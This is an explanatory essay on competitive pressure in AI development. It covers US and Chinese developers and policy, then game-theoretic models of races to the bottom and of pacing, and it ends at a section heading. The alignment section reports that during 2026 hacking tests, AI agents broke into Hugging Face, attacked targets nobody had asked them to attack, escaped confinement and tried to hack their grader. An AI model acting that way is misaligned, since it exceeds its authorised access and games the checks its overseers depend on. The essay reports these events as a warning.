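# The race to the bottom in AI, and the difference between leadership and dominance

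## The competitors and the terms of the debate

Companies compete to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete over whose country will develop such systems first and profit from them most. Journalists and politicians call both rivalries "the AI race". Supporters credit the race with the speed of recent progress, while critics fear that it rewards whoever takes the least care. By September 2026, the critics included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of two leading AI companies. Both asked the industry to slow down that month, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

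### Who competes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies can afford to, and most of those are American. OpenAI set off the present boom when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, sells the Claude models, and Google builds Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, also train large models. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of the others depend. On 29 September 2026, these six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Basu (2026) describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but President Donald Trump called the pact "morally binding", meaning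 that no court will enforce it.

The strongest models on public sale in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has the commercial momentum. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) opposed letting the company set the industry's pace but judged that it was winning the race, citing two consecutive profitable quarters and its success against OpenAI. Basu reported that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which leaked the same month, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The rivals also do business with one another. Anthropic, for example, is a major customer for data-centre capacity that Musk controls.

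China's developers include the internet groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Their best models trail the best American ones by some months. They are strongest in models that anyone may download. They are hampered by American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, though Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs domestic substitutes for these chips.

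The American and Chinese governments approach AI differently. In Basu's account, Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, and his administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised this preference on the day of the accord, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. China's government has guided AI development through a national plan since 2017 and directly supports many of the country's AI companies. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, he said that AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

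The European Union and the United Kingdom matter mainly as rule makers. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, the act has required developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. Britain has no general AI law, but it held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and runs the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, largely with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Europe has its own developers, such as Mistral in Paris, but none leads the field. Google DeepMind, which does much of Google's frontier research, is based in London, but its parent company is American.

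### Training, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over a large part of everything people have written. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Because engineers do not write the resulting abilities in by hand, developers learn much of what a model can do, and much of what it will do unasked, only by testing it afterwards.

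Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model. Companies get it by buying specialised chips, which they install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in a single data centre, and the electricity to run them. More compute generally yields a more capable model, though better methods can make up for a large shortfall. Because only a handful of firms can make the best chips, compute is also the input to AI that one government can most easily withhold from another.

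The finished weights are a file, and what the developer does with it matters a great deal for safety. With closed weights, the company keeps the file on its own machines and sells access. It can watch for abuse, correct a fault for all customers at once, or withdraw the model. With open weights, it lets anyone download the file. Outsiders can then study the model, adapt it and run it cheaply without asking permission, but they can also remove its protections, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Both sides have commercial interests in this choice. OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025 partly to answer DeepSeek's popular R1. When Amodei called for slower progress, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied, in a post that Berkowitz quotes, that the plan would "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

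Two terms for future AI recur in the debate, and neither has a fixed meaning. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually denotes a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. There is no agreed test for it, so well-informed people can disagree about whether it already exists. Superintelligence denotes a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Amodei has predicted AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", a phrase that Semafor quotes from an earlier essay. That level of ability lies somewhere between the two. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "AI", so in government documents the term now covers even a program that sorts benefit claims. Elsewhere it keeps its older, narrower meaning.

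These notions matter to the race because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If the process feeds on itself, a small lead could widen quickly. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the process had begun across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026.

### Alignment and safety work

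Alignment is the task of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody thought to test. One failure occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and, as Amodei recounts, tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

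Misuse is a separate danger, because a perfectly obedient model might help a criminal build a weapon. Safety work therefore has to address both the model's conduct and the people who use it. In practice, it consists of four kinds of activity.

- Testing: staff and outside evaluators try to draw out dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or in designing pathogens, and check whether the model deceives them. Some researchers also examine its internal workings.
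- Safeguards: developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of abusers.
- Security: they protect the weights from thieves, who could remove the safeguards, and confine the model during tests so that it cannot reach outside systems.
- Delay: they hold a model back, or slow its development, when the other work turns up a problem. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns.

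Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends heavily on choices of this kind. All of them have drawbacks. Thorough testing takes weeks in which a finished model earns nothing, filters turn away some honest customers, and strict security gets in the way of the company's own researchers. Delay hurts a company most, at least when rivals keep going. This is why there is interest in pacing, which means deliberately advancing capability more slowly than is possible so that safety work can catch up. Someone must also check that a company does what it has promised. Anthropic has committed to giving a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

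### Two contests

Firms compete for customers, investors and scarce researchers, and their government can impose a limit that binds them all. States compete for military strength, economic growth and influence over the standards that other countries adopt, and no authority stands above them. A remedy that works on companies in one country may be unavailable between Washington and Beijing, where each side has to be persuaded to accept a limit and then check whether the other is keeping to it.

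The contests are distinct, but a dispute in one can spread to the other, as happened with distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. This looked like a commercial complaint about competitors copying a product, but Anthropic also presented it as a matter of national security, warning that foreign firms could remove the safeguards and pass the abilities on to their countries' armies and intelligence services. Berkowitz reports that in September Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

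Such a ban would hurt Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic and give Beijing one more reason to treat AI as a struggle between nations. In turn, an American company that faces a costly safety rule at home can object that the rule helps China. Even advocates of slowing down have to answer this objection. Amodei, for example, argued that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

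### The language of the race, 2017 to 2026

- 20 July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, releases its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets the aim of world-leading AI by 2030; an English text is in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).
- 11 February 2019: Trump, in his first term, signs the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019).
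- 23 January 2025: Trump, in the first week of his second term, signs the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).
- 23 July 2025: the White House publishes *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a plan for "global AI dominance" in the words of Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.
- Early September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, leaves the industry and accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives", as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).
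- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk endorse it.

### The two claims

One claim is that competition erodes safety through a race to the bottom. Safety work takes time and money, so a developer that does it alone may fall behind. Each developer knows that the others are also tempted to cut back, so each cuts back a little for fear of losing, and all of them end up taking less care than any of them wanted. People who agree on little else accept some version of this claim. Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf, who would not trust Amodei's company or any other to police itself, quoted the remark and answered "Yes, absolutely." Amodei adds that competition can also produce a race to the top, in which competitors raise a standard because customers, regulators or rivals reward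 it. How strong each tendency is, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

The other claim is that governments are mistaking leadership for dominance. Leadership can mean being ahead or having willing followers. Dominance is the power to impose outcomes on others who cannot effectively refuse. A country might have the best models in the world and still be unable to dictate anything to a rival whose models are a few months behind. According to this argument, a government that confuses the two will take risks to gain control that a lead does not confer, and its rivals will see a bid for control and hurry to prevent it. Those who want to stay ahead have a serious reply. Amodei, for one, holds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a lead may be very valuable as protection, even to a country that does not want to dominate anyone.

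Either claim could be true without the other. Companies might cut corners for market share even if China had no AI industry, and governments might misjudge what a lead would bring them even if no developer cut corners. But if both claims are true, the two problems aggravate each other, because a competitor who believes that first place brings lasting control over everyone else will give up more safety to reach it.

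## What a race to the bottom is

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from American company law, where it described state governments competing for the fees that companies pay for their charters. Lawyers and economists have argued about such races for most of a century. Only some of their conclusions apply to AI.

### Charters, smokestacks and car exhausts

An American company may get its charter from any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In the nineteenth century most states limited how large a company could grow. New York capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. Smaller states found that they could earn money by selling charters with fewer restrictions. Justice Louis Brandeis told this history in his partial dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933),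 a Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. In his account, the big industrial states still believed in their limits but gave them up because companies could escape them by incorporating elsewhere, and the state would then lose both revenue and control. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. New York loosened its law in 1890, after companies had begun leaving for New Jersey. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, saying that the firm would otherwise go there.

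*The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) quotes a 1904 denunciation of the American states' drift "toward the lowest level of lax regulation". The modern wording comes from the law professor William Cary, who in 1974 condemned a "race for the bottom" led by Delaware. Cary argued that managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will write laws that favour managers over shareholders. These fees supplied an average of 17 percent of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014). Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would notice if a company incorporated under laws that were bad for shareholders. The company would pay more for capital, its share price would fall, and a buyer could take it over and dismiss the managers. Managers would therefore choose the laws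 shareholders preferred, and competition among the states would become a "race to the top", as Ahdieh (2012) describes Winter's position.

Cary and Winter agreed that the rules were getting laxer and disagreed only about whether that was bad. Swire therefore separates the question of whether competition makes rules laxer or stricter from the question of whether the result is desirable. In the full sense, a race to the bottom requires both a lower standard and an outcome that the competitors themselves would rather have avoided. Romano thinks the evidence from company law mostly favours Winter on whether the result is desirable. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubt that states compete at all, because no other state has seriously tried to copy Delaware's specialised court and high fees. Romano answers that states compete defensively, revising their laws to keep the companies they already have.

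Winter's argument is hard to apply to AI. As Romano notes, the costs of bad company law fall almost entirely on managers and shareholders, and shareholders who dislike the rules can sell their shares. An AI model can harm people who neither built nor used it, and they can't escape that harm by selling shares.

In 1992 the law professor Richard Revesz made a similar objection about pollution. The usual case for national environmental standards was that states would otherwise court factories with lax rules. Revesz restates his objection in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). He argues that a state courting a factory is selling the right to locate there, and that anyone who thinks competition among sellers of widgets is good has to explain why competition among states is bad. He relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which capital moves freely,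 workers stay put and no pollution crosses a border. A new factory raises wages and dirties the air. Each state loosens its rule only until the next unit of pollution would harm residents more than the extra wages would benefit them, so nobody gets dirtier air than they would choose. A state that taxes capital at more than the cost of the services it provides will tolerate too much pollution, because every factory also brings in revenue, while a state that subsidises factories will set rules that are too strict.

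Swire points out that the model assumes officials know the costs and benefits of every decision, no harm crosses a border, and officials do what their citizens want. These assumptions are even less realistic for AI, where the costs and benefits are harder to know in advance and a failure can spread to any country with an internet connection. Another of Revesz's arguments is harder to dismiss. If a national law sets the pollution standard, states that still want factories will compete on worker safety instead, and if the law sets that too, on consumer protection or taxes. Similarly, if a common rule for AI covered testing before release but not security, competition could shift to security.

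The political scientist David Vogel argued in 1995 that competition often raises standards. California had led on car-exhaust limits since the early 1970s. Carmakers that wanted to sell there had to meet its limits, and once they had paid for the technology, they had little reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Vogel called this the "California effect".

The evidence for the California effect is good on cars and mixed beyond them. The United States was the first country to limit car emissions, in 1970. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, as reported in Reason's *Regulatory Races*, counts 65 countries that have chosen to regulate them, 34 of them developing. Perkins and Neumayer's *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with Vogel's mechanism among developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets. Holzinger and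 Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* found a clear race to the top in environmental policy more broadly, across 24 countries from 1970 to 2005. But Fredriksson and Millimet's *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (2002) examined spending on pollution control across American states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California".

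Swire thinks Vogel's mechanism covers only a small subset of environmental laws. One reason may be that regulators in a strict market can inspect the exhaust system of a car sold there, but the smoke from the factory that made the car does not come with it. Similarly, an AI developer's customers soon notice a chatbot that insults them or loses their files, and they can switch to a competitor. But they cannot see how securely the company confines a model during testing, which is when the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped.

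### The conditions

Competition wears down care when four conditions hold together.

A race to the bottom requires that taking care slow developers down. Much safety work doesn't, because it also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and sells better, so developers will work on reliability without being pushed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, suggests treating the safety at risk in a race as a residual, meaning what is left after subtracting the safety that helps a competitor win. Weeks spent checking whether a finished model could help design a pathogen belong to that residual.

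A race to the bottom requires first place to be worth much more than second. If the runner-up can sell a similar product to about as many customers a few months later, companies have little reason to skip a test.

A race to the bottom can start without harm to outsiders, though such harm makes it much worse. Some critics think a race depends entirely on this harm, because if unsafe AI endangered only its developer and its customers, they would buy as much safety as they wanted, and competition would supply it. Dafoe disagrees. In a contest with one prize, whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the others' chances, so each competitor's extra effort hurts the rest, and all of them put too much into winning. He compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. People in such a contest can rationally gamble with their own safety,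 as leaders did with nuclear threats during the Cold War.

Finally, a race to the bottom happens only if nothing binds all the competitors at once. New York could cap the size of companies as long as they had to incorporate there. The cap failed because companies could incorporate in New Jersey instead, and New York had no power over New Jersey's charters.

The four conditions determine when a race is possible, but not how much pressure a given competitor faces. Dafoe defines competitive pressure as a slope. If p(e, r) is a company's chance of winning when it invests e in winning and its rival invests r, the pressure on the company is ∂p/∂e, the rate at which p rises as e increases and r stays the same. The company's incentive to cut corners is roughly this slope multiplied by the value of the prize.

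The pressure to skip testing is strongest between companies that are nearly level. Suppose that one month of extra testing would reduce a company's chance of finishing first from 50 to 35 percent when a rival is level with it. For a company two years ahead, the same month might reduce the chance from 99 to 98 percent, and for one two years behind, from 1 percent to a little less. Testing also has little effect on a company's chance of winning when luck decides the contest. A policy that helps a laggard catch up can therefore increase the pressure on every company, even if the policy has other merits. A leader's beliefs about its lead matter as much as the lead itself, since a leader that does not know how far ahead it is will behave as if the race were close.

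### Two players

A small example shows how the conditions combine. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. Each cell of the table gives the payoff to the developer on the left, then the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If its rival is hasty, it gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. Haste is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. A promise to be careful does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

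A fine of 1.5, or a serious chance of a disaster that the hasty developer could not escape, would lower the payoff for being the only hasty player from 4 to 2.5. A developer with a careful rival would then get 3 from care and 2.5 from haste, so two careful developers would have no reason to change. Two hasty developers would have no reason to change either, because a developer would still get only 1 from care against a hasty rival. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

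The developers still need some trust. If one of them thinks its rival will be careful with probability q, care has an average payoff of 1 + 2q and haste has an average payoff of 2 + 0.5q, so care is the better choice only when q exceeds two-thirds. Assurances can therefore decide the outcome of the new game, which they could not do in the original game because haste was better by exactly 1 at any level of trust.

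### RAND's model of the race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply this reasoning to two countries, with the United States and China in mind. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller positive payoff B from adopting what the first has built. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers.

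Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game. The paper's title refers to only one of its two results.

In a made-up example where A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the left-hand side is 2.

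| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, a country gains by being the only one to accelerate (7 against 6). When c is 3, it loses by doing so (5 against 6), and mutual care becomes stable. The prize and the speeds are the same in both columns, and only the damage the two governments expect from haste changes.

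The strongest assumption is that exactly one country develops AGI. If both develop it a few months apart, the loser has its own system and can also learn from the winner's, so A − B shrinks to the value of a few months' lead. If B rises from 2 to 7 in the example and c stays at 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 8.25, less than the 8.5 each country gets when both are careful. The dilemma disappears even though the danger has not increased. The case for a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on believing that second place is far worse than first, which is close to believing that leading in AI brings dominance.

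Abraham and colleagues also fix c at the same amount whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, joining it adds no further danger, so accelerating is always the best response. In reality, a second reckless programme would add to the chance of disaster. If it added more than 2 to the cost in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even against a hasty rival. In the model, both governments also see the risks the same way. If one government thought c was negligible and the other thought it was enormous, the first would accelerate and, by the model's logic, the second would have to follow. Trump's dismissals of the danger would then matter more than Xi's stated concern about human control. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and a cost that grows with the number of accelerating countries among the extensions still to be made. They also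 assume that governments direct the pace of development, although American companies largely set their own.

A second version lets the countries choose again in every round. With probability p AGI does not arrive in a given round, and the countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they have: C each if both are careful, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to a single pace for the whole game, mutual care is stable when

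((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

When c is 1 and p is 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.11. If careful development earned even that much more per round than accelerating alone, countries could sustain cooperation even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But accelerating alone may well earn more per round. In that case, countries can still sustain careful development if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, provided that C exceeds D and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

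Work that starts from different assumptions also finds that the kind of game depends on how great the danger is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on superintelligence, allows for the possibility that neither side builds it. The race then stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise conclude that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which cooperation is the better strategy if each side can rely on the other. At RAND, Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a series of such games could create conditions for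 cooperation. None of these models can establish the true probability of catastrophe, so people who disagree about it will still disagree about which game they are in.

### What is not a race to the bottom

Ordinary competition also makes companies cut things, and usually nobody minds. A budget hotel has thinner towels than an expensive one because its guests would rather pay less. The guests know what they are getting, they bear the consequences, and the hotel's owners do not wish some authority had stopped them.

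Harm to outsiders is also a separate problem from a race to the bottom, though people often confuse the two. Revesz gives the example of a state that keeps its own air clean but encourages factories to build tall chimneys near the border, so the smoke comes down in the next state. The neighbours suffer even though nobody has lowered a standard to attract industry. Conversely, a state might accept filthy air for its own residents to win a factory, without sending smoke to anyone else.

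In a tragedy of the commons, many users wear out something they share, such as a fishery. Each boat gains from its own extra catch whether or not it catches more than the next boat, and the damage depends on the total catch. In a race, rank matters. The order of finish stays the same if every developer doubles its speed, whereas fishermen who all double their effort land more fish until the stock collapses. AI development has elements of both. Public trust in the technology is a commons that an accident at any company could deplete, even a company that was never in contention.

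The same competitors can race to the top when taking precautions helps them win. If hospitals will buy only models that have passed an outside audit, a developer gains customers by passing one, and its rivals have to follow. The same developer may still be racing to the bottom on precautions that customers can't inspect.

### Telling pressure from excuse

Airlines compete fiercely but still fly very safely. They share safety rules, and a regulator can ground a carrier that skips required maintenance, so no airline can undercut another by skipping it. As Revesz would expect, they compete on legroom and baggage fees instead. Decades of accident investigations have also taught regulators which precautions matter, an advantage that AI developers lack.

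A company can be careless even without rivals. A monopolist might skip a safety test because the test costs money and other people would bear the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics among the factors that make AI risks worse. A truce between competitors would do nothing about indifference, but fines or liability for damage might. Merging all AI developers into one would likewise end the race without guaranteeing that the remaining company would be careful.

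It is harder to judge a company that says it would be more careful if its rivals were, and sometimes this is true. New York's governor could support a similar claim by citing the companies that had already left for New Jersey. New Jersey's defence was much weaker, since it had loosened its law to attract them.

A company that skips a precaution because of competitive pressure would take it if a rule bound all its rivals to do the same, whereas a company using that pressure as an excuse would look for another reason not to. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, but they can look for signs. If rivalry is the real cause, the company should become less careful when a competitor catches up and more careful again when it has a comfortable lead. It should keep the precautions that don't slow it down, because rivalry gives it no reason to drop them. It should also want a common rule and accept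 inspection under it. Support for a rule is weaker evidence when the rule would lock in the supporter's lead, which was roughly Palihapitiya's complaint about Amodei's plan to slow down, and stronger evidence when the rule would burden the supporter more than its rivals.

Citing rivals as a reason to race can be partly self-fulfilling, even when it is sincere. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." This remark does harm in the coordination game, though it would change nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would hurry anyway. A rival that believes the remark will estimate the chance of mutual care at less than two-thirds, and hurrying then becomes its best choice.

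## How models of competition predict a loss of safety

The developers in the payoff tables could choose only between care and haste. A real developer decides how much care to take, often without knowing how close its rivals are, and can change its mind later. Economists and political scientists have built models with these features, and in nearly all of them competitors can end up taking less care than they would if they decided jointly. The models differ on what makes the loss of safety larger, and therefore on practical questions such as whether companies should be open about their progress.

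### How much care a team gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much later work extends or responds to their model. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

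A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as the gap between the most and least capable possible teams.

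If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and his co-authors thought teams were close to this level of ignorance in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. We can find s by considering what happens when one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

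- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the gain and the cost are equal. So se/μ = 1/n, which gives

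s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1 it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Extra teams do harm because they leave the gain from cutting corners unchanged while making each team less likely to be the winner, the only one whose carelessness matters. Lower enmity helps a good deal. If e falls to one half, two teams take complete care, and the risk with five falls to 60 percent.

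If each team knows its own capability c but not the others', it chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), so weak teams make up for their weakness by taking risks. If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that much safety, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a small margin takes very little care.

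The table gives the risk of disaster when e = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 2, two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. With μ = 2 and two teams, a team without this information has an even chance of winning and too much to lose by being careless. If it learns that it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, it has less reason to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues call this effect an information hazard.

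### Racing towards a loss

A team in that model would always rather win than lose, but it might still wish that nobody were building the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) work out when that happens in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

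Firms race "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one. In an invented example, five firms have equal chances of winning a prize worth 5. Once anyone reaches AGI, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which nobody gets the prize and every firm loses 10. A firm in the race expects 0.8 × 5/5 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If it leaves and the danger stays about the same, it expects −2. Every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, which would be worth 0, but none leaves.

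This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support a common rule out of self-interest, because it relieves the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. The model does not show that any particular executive is sincere, since one who only wanted to hold back rivals would also ask for regulation.

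### When firms can respond to each other

Armstrong's teams choose only once, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability is no higher than the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and α is larger than β.

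Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they live with the danger. If both pace themselves, moving at speed g, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), and they are safe. Racing therefore buys extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). The danger it brings is λeff, the constant rate of disaster that would do as much damage to profits as the changing risk the racers actually face. Joint pacing pays when

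λeff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Let α be 2, β be 1, g be 0.5 and the firms' discount rate be 3. The right-hand side is then 0.5. If λeff is 0.9, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 times the current rate of profit and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times, so both firms would rather pace.

The firms may still race. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, and a danger of 0.9 is not enough to justify that loss. When λeff is between 0.5 and 1, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing of this kind. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

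Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, since firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. It also helps if firms are patient. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Suppose a rival can see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a delay of L. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. In the example, with a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold, a firm earns 0.400 from pacing. Cheating earns it 0.345 if its rival reacts at once and 0.417 if its rival never finds out. Cheating becomes the better choice, and the agreement fails, when the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the model's units of time. Fudenberg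 and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators.

### How much time a common rule would buy

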